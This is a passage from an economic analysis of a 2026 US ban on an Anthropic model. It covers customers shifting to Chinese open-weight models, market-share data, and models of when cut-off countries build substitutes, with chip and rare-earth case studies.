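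Openness is probably better at attracting customers than at keeping them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that expects a competitor to enter its market. A company that builds a product on the developer's model gradually learns how to adapt that model, which gives it a reason to stay. Openness encourages the company to adopt the model, but the published tools and methods also make it easier to switch to the competitor later. If most of the company's experience carries over, the developer has a harder time keeping it as a customer. The analysis fits Z.ai only loosely, because Z.ai was a challenger rather than an established leader, but customers who chose GLM-5.2 because it was open and cheap could leave just as easily for the next open model.

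Open-weight models also offer customers a security that closed models cannot, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the US government helped create this appeal by banning Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller states as one of several hedges against a cut-off. However, this security covers only the copy a customer already has. A developer can keep its next model closed, and its government can require it to do so. Beijing's draft controls made such a requirement more likely in October.

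The ban clearly strengthened only the last of these reasons. It also gave developers a reason to charge more. In the invented example, the rival can earn 1.75 by charging while the leader is absent, so it forgoes nine times as much as before if it gives the model away.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is listed in Hong Kong. It first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service, which cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. The weights were due the following week under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model.

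Z.ai built its marketing around the ban without naming Anthropic. In its launch post, it complained that access to frontier models had ended "for non-technical reasons" (The Context, *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, 2026). It wrote elsewhere that frontier intelligence should not "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, 2026). Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*). If so, the United States could not easily cut off the chips used to train it either.

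Nobody can train a model of this size in a day, so GLM-5.2 must have been almost ready before the directive. Z.ai could change only the sales pitch and perhaps the launch date at short notice.

On Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the announcement, Z.ai's shares rose as much as 48% and closed 32.8% higher. Investors were reacting to both a strong new model and a competitor's ban, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

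Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after the ban ended. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. That put it third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and tokens that a model writes cost more than tokens it reads. Taboga compares the models on listed price and on the cost of running all the index's tests.

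| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |

The second column is the better guide to what a customer pays, because some models generate far more text than others to finish the same task. On this measure, GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much as Fable 5, and Kimi K3 cost a little under half as much.

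Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By late August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. A developer can therefore publish weights and still try to charge the largest companies that use them. The ban may have made charging more attractive, which would explain the higher price and the talks. But Kimi K3 was also better than any earlier open-weight model, which would justify a higher price on its own, and Fable 5 was already back on sale.

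Investors treated Kimi K3 as a bigger threat to other Chinese developers than to American ones. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%, while futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6% that month. They had fallen by 17% after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, because investors thought that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

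Taboga thinks investors saw Kimi K3 as evidence of another credible supplier at existing prices, not of a cheaper way to make AI. Until then, Z.ai had offered the best open-weight model, and it had little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, fell about 1%. Taboga does not attribute the price changes to the release alone, because over the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely, and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed.

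American developers responded quickly. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the index. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, published its first open-weight model, and Nvidia was expanding its own range, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Customers who wanted open weights had American options, although the best open-weight models were Chinese.

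Customers who wanted to depend on neither country could turn to Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" such models, along with Chinese ones. Lewis expected that customers would not turn to Europe, leaving China as the only alternative. Usage data show little sign of a large move to Mistral or Cohere. *Quantitative Analysis* lists the shares of eight suppliers of AI models used on the routing service OpenRouter in June, and neither company is among them. Such data would miss direct contracts, which large companies and ministries usually use to buy AI services.

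### How good were the replacements?

Kimi K3 trailed the American models most in cybersecurity, the field that had prompted the ban. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included a simulated network attack. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven.

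The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards turned off to measure their full capability. A security firm abroad would normally buy them with the safeguards on, which would make them refuse some of its legitimate requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. For that firm, the practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller than in the tests. The institutes also called the results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall score comes from a single set of 41 tasks.

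The gap between open-weight and closed models had been narrowing before Kimi K3. Earlier in the summer, the British institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed during 2026, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. The gap in general ability was even smaller. In September, Kimi K3 was four points behind Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. Anthropic had a newer model, Opus 5.5, in use by October, so the September gap doesn't show where the models stood at the end of the year.

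Most users were not buying the best model anyway. In August, the average model on OpenRouter, weighted by use, scored about 23% below the best one available, according to the blog post *model release exhaustion*. That average model cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5 (an average of its prices for reading and writing). In the two-supplier example's terms, most of this traffic came from users with a low taste for quality, so a ban on Fable 5 could hardly have driven them away.

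### OpenRouter's market shares

The figures most often quoted as proof that customers switched to Chinese models come from OpenRouter. Published shares for these models range from about half to almost nine-tenths, largely because they are calculated from different totals.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore handled 53% of all tokens, but 85% of those handled by the top nine. The remaining 80 trillion tokens went to lower-ranked models, which Yicai's totals do not break down by country.

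Other published shares cover different dates and count different things. Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) describes the February figure as a share of all tokens, while CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) counts only the top nine entries in the ranking. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives shares of open-weight use only. It summarises OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers the twelve months to November.

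| Period in 2026 | What the figure measures | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (Gülen) | Chinese models | 61% | All tokens |
| April (CodeSOTA) | Chinese developers | 52% | Tokens of the top nine |
| Week of 20 July (Taboga) | Closed models of four US developers | 23% | All tokens |
| Week to 22 November (Yicai Global) | Six Chinese models | 53% | All tokens |
| The same week | The same six models | 85% | Tokens of the top nine |
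| Eight weeks to late November (凤凰网科技) | Seven Chinese developers | 87% | Open-weight tokens |
| Week of 23 November (OpenRouter) | Open-weight models from any country | 78% | All tokens |
| Late November (OpenRouter) | Closed models from any country | Nearly 75% | Money spent |

Multiplying the 78% by the 87% suggests that Chinese open-weight models handled roughly two-thirds of all tokens in late November. The two figures cover different periods, so this is only an estimate, but it is probably more accurate than 53% or 85%.

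Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models have grown from "a small fraction" to over half of use since March, which contradicts Gülen's figure of 61% in February. Even so, open-weight models' share clearly rose over the year, from 31% of all tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% a year later.

The American developers lost share in a market that was growing very fast. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January to 23% in July. Weekly use of these models still almost tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens. Many customers may have kept their existing work on American models and sent new work to cheaper ones.

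Much of the new work came from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. At each step, an agent usually sends the model its earlier instructions and results again, so token totals count the same text many times. In November, accounts that behaved like agents made 21% of the requests on OpenRouter but sent 79% of the tokens. A customer who moved one coding agent to DeepSeek could therefore use more tokens than hundreds of people who kept asking Claude questions. Free trials can also raise the totals by attracting people who only want to test a new model.

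Closed models accounted for only about a fifth of the tokens in late November but nearly three-quarters of the spending, because they cost much more per token. Total spending on OpenRouter had grown 8.4-fold since early January, so spending on closed models must have grown at least sixfold.

OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the market. They exclude requests sent directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, use through large cloud companies or consumer apps, and use of open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. The data therefore undercount both sales of American models and use of Chinese ones, and nobody knows which undercount is larger.

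### What American businesses paid for

Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards and handles bills for businesses, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. In July, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and 39.7% paid OpenAI, up 0.23 points, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The two figures overlap because a business can pay both.

Anthropic also seems to have gained customers during the ban. Its share was 41% in May, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), and the July figures imply about 42.4% in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that it rose slightly to 43.8% in August.

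Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable 5, but then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. Businesses apparently kept paying Anthropic for its older models but spent less than they would have with Fable 5 available, a difference that a count of customers does not show. This is the most direct evidence that the ban cost Anthropic money, and it suggests the loss was short-lived.

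In Ramp's data, the share of AI-buying businesses that paid a platform for hosting open-weight models rose too, from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Some of these platforms were already among Ramp's fastest-growing suppliers in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, so this growth also began before the ban.

The companies that publicly explained their move cited cost and control. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Qwen, and its technology chief said a specialised model could do the job for less. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a new model on Kimi K3 and found that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Three companies are too few to generalise from,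 and a company worried about US policy might prefer not to say so.

The main weakness of Ramp's data is that the company's customers are American. They lost Fable 5 in June like everyone else, but had less reason to fear that a future order would single them out. Foreign businesses were the most likely to change supplier because of the ban, and Ramp has no data on them.

### Why the ban's own effect is hard to isolate

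Chinese models were ahead of American ones on OpenRouter before the directive. According to Gordon, the four most-used models in the week it took effect came from Chinese companies. By Yicai's count, the week to 22 November was the thirtieth in a row that Chinese models had led, so the run began at the beginning of May.

The daily figures for June are a better test of timing. *Quantitative Analysis* gives Z.ai's traffic on OpenRouter before, during and after the launch of GLM-5.2, counting only the text that users sent to the models.

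| Date in June | Z.ai's tokens per day (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2–12 (average) | 63 |
| 13 (Saturday, first full day of the ban) | 42 |
| 14 | 36 |
| 15 | 50 |
| 16 (GLM-5.2 appears on OpenRouter) | 262 |
| 17 | 600 |
| 22–30 (average) | about 330 |

Traffic did not rise in the first three days of the ban, and on the Monday it was still below its earlier average. It rose only when GLM-5.2 arrived on 16 June. New models usually attract a burst of trials, so much of this increase would probably have happened without a ban. Some customers may also have been looking for a replacement since 12 June and found one in GLM-5.2. The daily totals don't show how many customers were replacing a model and how many were just trying a new one.

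*Quantitative Analysis* nevertheless concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. It reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the last week of the month, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%. But its own daily figures imply that GLM started with nearly 2%, not zero. The starting week also makes Anthropic's loss look larger, because Fable 5 came out on 9 June and lifted Anthropic's share that week. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share in the last week of June was down by only 1.5 points, and its traffic was up by about a fifth.

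Market shares also do not show how customers moved between suppliers. OpenAI's share rose by 1.6 points between the same two weeks, so some of Anthropic's customers may have switched to another American supplier, which would not count as displacement.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the ban began. The research firm Forrester expected the direct loss to be small because few companies had had time to build anything on the model. Three days of sales also provide almost no evidence of what demand would have been without the ban. Later sales are a poor guide to that demand, because Fable 5 returned with a weekly usage limit and new billing, and soon faced competition from GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5. By July it accounted for 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the low share to Fable 5's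 high price and US rules on data retention.

A better test would compare foreign customers with similar American ones. Both groups lost Fable 5 for eighteen days and saw the same new models and price cuts. Only the foreign customers had reason to fear another order based on nationality. As an invented example, if the share of spending that went to non-American models rose from 10% to 18% among foreign customers between spring and autumn, and from 6% to 11% among American ones, the ban's extra effect on foreigners would be 8 minus 5, or 3 percentage points.

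This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. That is doubtful, because low prices had already made Chinese models popular in developing countries. To check, researchers would need several months of data from before June and would have to compare customers of similar size doing similar work. They would also have to measure spending at constant prices, because a customer who moves to a model at a tenth of the price would otherwise seem to have cut its use by 90%, even if its use hasn't changed.

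Foreign customers of OpenAI and Google would make a useful second comparison. If foreign customers left Anthropic but stayed with the other two, they were probably reacting to the outage or to Anthropic's dispute with its government. If they left all three, they were more likely reacting to the risk of relying on any American supplier. The AI companies could run both comparisons from their billing records, which show each customer's country and monthly spending.

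## When does being cut off make a country build its own?

The customers who left Anthropic in 2026 moved to models that already existed. Building a replacement, or substitution, costs far more, and the builder must spend most of the money before it knows whether it will need the result. A government deciding whether to build faces much the same problem as a household deciding whether to buy insurance.

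### A backup as an investment

Suppose a country relies on a foreign AI model and could build a backup for 300 (all numbers here are invented). The backup is worth 70 in any year in which the country is cut off, and nothing in other years because the foreign model is better. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is p, the backup is worth 70p a year on average. At a discount rate of 10%, a sum received every year is worth ten times that amount today, so the backup is worth 700p. Building it is worthwhile if 700p is more than 300, so p must be above about 43%.

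A country that starts from an open-weight model pays only to adapt and host it. If that cuts the cost to 70, building a backup is worthwhile when the risk of being cut off is above 10%. A scare that raised a government's estimate of that risk from 5% to 15% would then justify adapting an open-weight model, but not building one from scratch.

The cheap backup is probably also worse. If it provides only 35 of value in a year of cut-off, it is worth having when the chance of cut-off is above 20%. It also weakens the case for building from scratch, which costs 230 more and adds only 35 in each year of cut-off, so building is the better choice only when that chance is above 66%. By publishing weights, Chinese developers may therefore make other countries more likely to have some backup but less likely to train a frontier model of their own.

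Time matters because a backup that takes years to build brings benefits later, and an AI model becomes outdated as newer ones appear.

| Backup | Cost | Worth in a year of cut-off | Pays above a yearly chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 300 | 70 | 43% |
| From scratch, ready after five years | 300 | 70 | 69% |
| From scratch, losing 30% of its value each year | 300 | 70 at first | never |
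| On an open-weight base | 70 | 70 | 10% |
| On an open-weight base, half as useful | 70 | 35 | 20% |
| On an open-weight base, losing 30% of its value each year | 70 | 70 at first | 40% |

A backup that took nine years to build would not be worth its cost even if the cut-off were certain. A country can keep the backup from losing value by training new versions, but then it has to keep paying for them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that frontier AI needs huge amounts of capital and that chips and memory are in short supply, both of which raise the cost of building. They also argue that dependence on foreign models becomes a serious security risk if countries need frontier AI to defend critical infrastructure, which would raise the value of a backup.

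The length of a cut-off matters as much as its likelihood. If an eighteen-day ban like the one in June 2026 came every year, a backup would save about 3.5 a year and be worth 35 in total, which is half the cost of even the cheap version. The June ban therefore gave a country reason to build a backup only if the country took it as a sign of longer bans to come.

A private developer also has less reason to build than its country does, because it cannot charge for all the harm that a backup prevents. If it could collect half the benefit, it would build from scratch only above 86%. Governments that want a backup therefore usually have to subsidise it. Allied governments can also hedge more cheaply, for example by negotiating guaranteed access.

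### How a seller can keep a buyer from building

A seller that wants to keep its customer can try to make building a substitute unattractive. Economists first worked this out for oil, where importing countries could develop other sources of energy.

In *Strategic Considerations in Invention and Innovation* (1983), Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert showed that an importing country might invent a substitute before it planned to use it, or delay an invention it could have had sooner at no extra cost. Delay can benefit the importer if the exporter responds by improving supply. Olsen, in *Strategic Considerations in Invention and Innovation; The Case of Natural Resources Revisited* (1988), confirmed that this can happen, but under fewer conditions than economists had thought.

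The 1983 paper also found that an exporter might deter invention by setting high prices, even though high prices make a substitute more attractive today. A likely explanation is that high prices slow sales, which leaves more oil in the ground to compete with the invention later.

In *Strategic resource dependence*, Gerlagh and Liski (2008) reached the opposite result by adding a delay between the decision to build a substitute and its arrival. In their model, a single seller owns a limited stock of oil, s. The buyer can pay once for a substitute that arrives k years later and then provides a benefit of ū every year. Until then, the buyer has only the remaining oil to use, at s/k a year.

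Let u(q) be the buyer's yearly benefit from q units of oil after paying for them, and u′ the benefit of one more unit. The seller keeps the buyer from building by supplying just enough to satisfy

u(q) = ū + q × u′(s/k).

The left side is what the buyer gets this year by waiting. On the right, ū is a year of the substitute's benefits, which the buyer gives up by waiting. The last term is the loss from using up oil that the buyer will need while the substitute is being built. As the stock shrinks, each remaining unit becomes more valuable for that period, so the seller has to offer more to keep the buyer waiting.

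As an example with invented numbers, suppose the buyer's benefit is the square root of q, and the substitute takes five years to build and then provides a benefit of 1 a year.

| Oil left | Yearly supply | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 125 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| 45 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

The buyer starts building a substitute when 20 units of oil are left, and uses 4 units a year until the substitute is ready. Before building starts, the seller increases supply as the oil runs out, whereas standard theory predicts that supply falls. The buyer also gets better terms when the substitute takes longer to build. If it took one year instead of five, a seller with 125 units left would supply only 1.10 units a year.

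Oil exporters seem to consider whether high prices will lead to substitutes. Gerlagh and Liski quote a Saudi foreign-policy adviser, Adel al-Jubeir, who warned in 2007 that excessive prices "encourage the development of alternative energy sources". But the result depends on the assumptions. In *Innovation and Natural Resources* (1995), Harris and Vickers made the date of invention uncertain and found that the exporter's output often falls over time, although it can rise.

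A seller of AI models or chip designs, like a seller of oil, has to leave the buyer at least as well off as the replacement would. The part of the theory about a shrinking stock does not apply, because models and designs do not run out. The seller has to offer better terms when the buyer risks being cut off. In a later paper, Gerlagh and Liski (2014) assume that only the seller knows how much oil is left, so a sudden cut in supply can surprise the buyer. The buyer accepts this risk only in return for low prices beforehand.

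Low prices can discourage a buyer from building a replacement if it would use that replacement every day. But the backup in the first example is useful only during a cut-off, so a discount in normal years does not make it less valuable. To discourage that kind of replacement, the seller has to make a cut-off less likely, for example by lowering the yearly chance from 20% to below 10% for a buyer with an open-weight base.

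### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some American opponents of chip controls make a similar argument about China. An article in UnHerd argues that Chinese AI companies will keep buying Nvidia's chips as long as those are better than Chinese ones, which limits Chinese chipmakers' revenue. Forcing China to build its own complete supply chain would end this dependence and the leverage that comes with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has complained that the controls forced the company to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

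The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in *Export controls shrink global markets US semiconductors need to survive* (2023) that export controls leave American chipmakers with less money for research and help Chinese chipmakers grow large enough to cut prices.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also wants China to depend on imported advanced chips, but its *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommends limiting China's access to what it needs to make them. In the backup example, selling chips lowers the chance of a cut-off, and withholding the tools raises the cost of building. A government could do both, because both serve the same goal.

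One drawback of the strategy is that the chips also train Chinese models. The strategy also depends on buyers believing that supply will last, which Nvidia cannot promise because Washington decides what it may sell. Under case-by-case review of H200 exports, Chinese companies may be able to buy chips now but cannot be sure they will be able to next year.

The oil models also treat the importing country as a single buyer. A Chinese AI company might accept the risk of a cut-off to get better foreign chips. The Chinese government, which has to consider the whole economy and the armed forces, can reject that trade-off and make companies buy domestic chips.

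### The 2007 rule on military end uses

Whether companies really invest more after losing a foreign supplier is hard to measure, because governments usually restrict the technologies that other countries are already trying to develop. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a useful comparison in an earlier US rule. (None of them worked on the study of sabotage by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman.)

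In June 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. Its 2006 draft list covered 77 categories of physical products, which the bureau cut to 59 after a review. The bureau considered each product's military uses first, then how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it.

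The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only products removed from the list. They followed both groups from 2000 to 2013 and measured how the gap between them changed after the rule. They also allowed for differences between counties in each year and for each company's earlier growth and research.

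The rule cut affected companies' imports of controlled products from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss.

| Outcome at affected companies | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
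| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Private companies accounted for the increase in innovation, but there were too few state-owned companies for a clear result. Companies that had applied for patents before 2007 increased their applications more than the others, which suggests experience makes it easier to respond to a cut-off.

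The large percentages partly reflect low starting points. The share of companies with any research spending rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share with any patent application by 2.8 points. The percentages also come from a mathematical transformation needed to handle companies with no patents, and its results can depend on the units of measurement. This may be why total applications appear to rise by less than either of their two parts.

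Chinese suppliers of the controlled products also filed 361% more patent applications in the controlled technologies, but that is only 0.07 more per supplier each year, from a base of about 0.02. The researchers identified these suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so they may have missed firms that had closed by then and included some that began supplying only after the rule.

The increases in patents and inventors remained after matching each affected company with a similar one from the comparison group, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which used far fewer companies, confirmed the rise in patents in controlled technologies but not the rise in total patents.

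A patent application does not show that a company can make a product, let alone at a competitive price and quality. The affected companies' sales and capital fell, so any replacements did not fully make up for the lost imports. The study leaves open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in productivity. It did check whether companies had just copied foreign technology, and found that applications the patent office later granted also increased. The office should reject copies of existing inventions.

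One weakness of the comparison is that the US government kept controls on the products with the clearest military uses, and the Chinese government may have been planning more support for those technologies anyway. The two groups had similar trends in patenting before 2007, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a change in Chinese policy around the same time. Still, the study is good evidence that companies try harder to innovate when they lose a supplier, though much weaker evidence that they succeed.

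Wanting to depend less on foreign technology may not be enough. Soviet analysts saw the need to reduce their country's heavy dependence, but reform did not follow, according to a Hoover Institution study of export controls. The study concludes that the planned economy prevented the Soviet Union from using Western technology to innovate. In terms of the backup example, a country like this can face a high risk of being cut off and still not build its own technology because the cost is too high.

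### Chemicals for South Korea and rare earths from China

In July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. They were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon; photoresists, light-sensitive coatings; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Japan said South Korea's export controls were too weak. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during Japan's colonial rule.

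The South Korean government paid for research into replacements, and the chemical companies Soulbrain and SK Materials began or expanded production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride. By 2020, imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan had fallen by more than four-fifths from their 2018 level, according to South Korean trade statistics. But South Korea still bought most of its photoresists from Japan, whose methods for making them are harder to copy. Japan lifted the special licensing for the three chemicals in March 2023.

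South Korea's chip factories kept running, so the country's response came mostly from fear of losing supplies. That fear makes sense because a shortage of a cheap chemical can stop a very valuable industry. If a backup costs 10 instead of 300 and is still worth 70 in a year of cut-off, building it is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 1.4%. The import figures do not show how much South Korea made itself, because some of the replacement supply came from other countries.

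In 2010, China mined more than nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and other products. That year it cut its export quotas for them by about 40%, which affected many countries at once. According to Liu and colleagues, Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that the cuts led to new supply from elsewhere and more innovation in industries that use a lot of rare earths.

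Rare earth prices rose steeply until 2011 and then collapsed, partly because users had found ways to use less. Molycorp, an American company that had reopened a mine in California while prices were high, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas, an Australian company with loans backed by the Japanese government, survived. A private supplier can therefore fail even if its product would be valuable in the next cut-off, because it has to earn money until then.

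By 2020, China's share of rare earth mining had fallen to about 60%, but it still did nearly nine-tenths of the refining. When it again restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025, carmakers in other countries soon ran short of magnets. Fifteen years after the first cuts, other countries had replaced much of China's mining but not its refining, which is more difficult.

### Chinese AI chips since 2022

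China has replaced American AI chips on a much larger scale. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, Huang told the Associated Press in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of shipments had fallen to 34%, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

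| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

The five Chinese suppliers in the table had a combined share of 47%. IDC tracks six more, so the total Chinese share was between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July.

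Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which made up for about half of Nvidia's decline. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers shipped more than they had the year before.

These shares are based on the number of chips shipped, so a weak chip counts as much as a powerful one. In a hypothetical case where the average Nvidia chip did twice as much work as the average chip from other suppliers, Nvidia's 34% of shipments would provide 51% of the new computing power. 凤凰网 notes that IDC did not say which chips made up Nvidia's share or whether it included advanced models such as the B200 and B300. The figures also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

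Chinese chips lag most in training frontier models, where Li reports that Nvidia still led in July. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, which suggests that Chinese chips can do this work, but one model is little evidence of how much the training cost or how long it took. Running a finished model is less demanding, so developers can switch to domestic chips for that before they switch for training.

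Chinese companies can design a replacement for an Nvidia chip more easily than they can make it in large numbers. Bown and Wang (2024) found in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* that China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, was several years behind Taiwan's TSMC in making processors. Chinese firms were also weak in chipmaking equipment and design software. Only one company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government restricts its exports to China.

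### Would Beijing have done it anyway?

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Bown and Wang trace the effort to guidelines from 2014 and to the Made in China 2025 plan, which set targets for Chinese chipmakers' market share. A state investment fund launched in 2014 has raised tens of billions of dollars for the industry. Over one five-year period, government support for SMIC and another large chip company, Tsinghua Unigroup, exceeded 30% of their yearly revenue.

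The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, quotes chip goals from China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 (FDD (2025)). That plan came before the 2022 controls but after the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips in 2019, so it could have been partly a reaction to those earlier restrictions. The 2014 guidelines are better evidence that China would have tried to build its own chip industry anyway.

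Eight years of subsidies before 2022 had not persuaded Chinese AI companies to give up Nvidia. The controls changed what these companies could buy, and Bown and Wang point out that many Chinese companies that used to buy from American firms now had a reason to buy domestic chips. Their orders give chipmakers production experience as well as revenue, and that experience can lower costs. In memory chips, unit costs fell by about 20% each time a maker's total output doubled.

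Huawei is the clearest example. After losing access to American technology, it developed its own chips and operating system and returned to the market for advanced smartphones. Branstetter (2024), in *Export controls and U.S.-China technology competition in an interdependent world*, found that Huawei replaced the restricted components faster than expected. He credits the strong incentives the controls created, but Huawei also had more help than most companies could count on, because preferential access to China's enormous 5G network programme made up for lost sales abroad.

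The controls also slowed China down. Without the best foreign equipment, Chinese chipmakers have to use more difficult methods to make advanced chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls promoted Chinese self-reliance, but accepts that they gave the United States more time. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains that the value of that time depends on how soon AI reaches the abilities that matter most.

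The two kinds of control therefore probably had opposite effects on substitution. The ban on chips gave Chinese chipmakers customers, and the ban on equipment made it harder to serve them. Older types of chip could be used to estimate the first effect, because the United States left foreign firms free to sell them in China and Chinese factories largely free to buy the equipment to make them. If Chinese suppliers had gained market share as quickly in these chips as in AI chips, Beijing's own policy would be a likelier cause than the ban on chips. The comparison would need care, since older chips are easier to make and China already produced them in large numbers.

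Market share in 2026 also no longer reflects the effect of American controls alone, because some of Nvidia's decline is China's choice. By the time Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead, according to the Associated Press. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

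That choice is a problem for the strategy of selling chips to keep China dependent. In the backup example, a country that has already spent the 300 does not get it back if the risk of a cut-off falls from 50% to 5%, so it has no reason to abandon what it has built. It may even restrict imports to help its new industry keep improving. Washington might have delayed China's replacement of American chips by allowing free sales before 2022. By 2026, when Huawei was shipping more than half a million AI chips in six months, renewed American sales could prevent much less of that replacement.

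## What do allied governments do when their access can be cut off?

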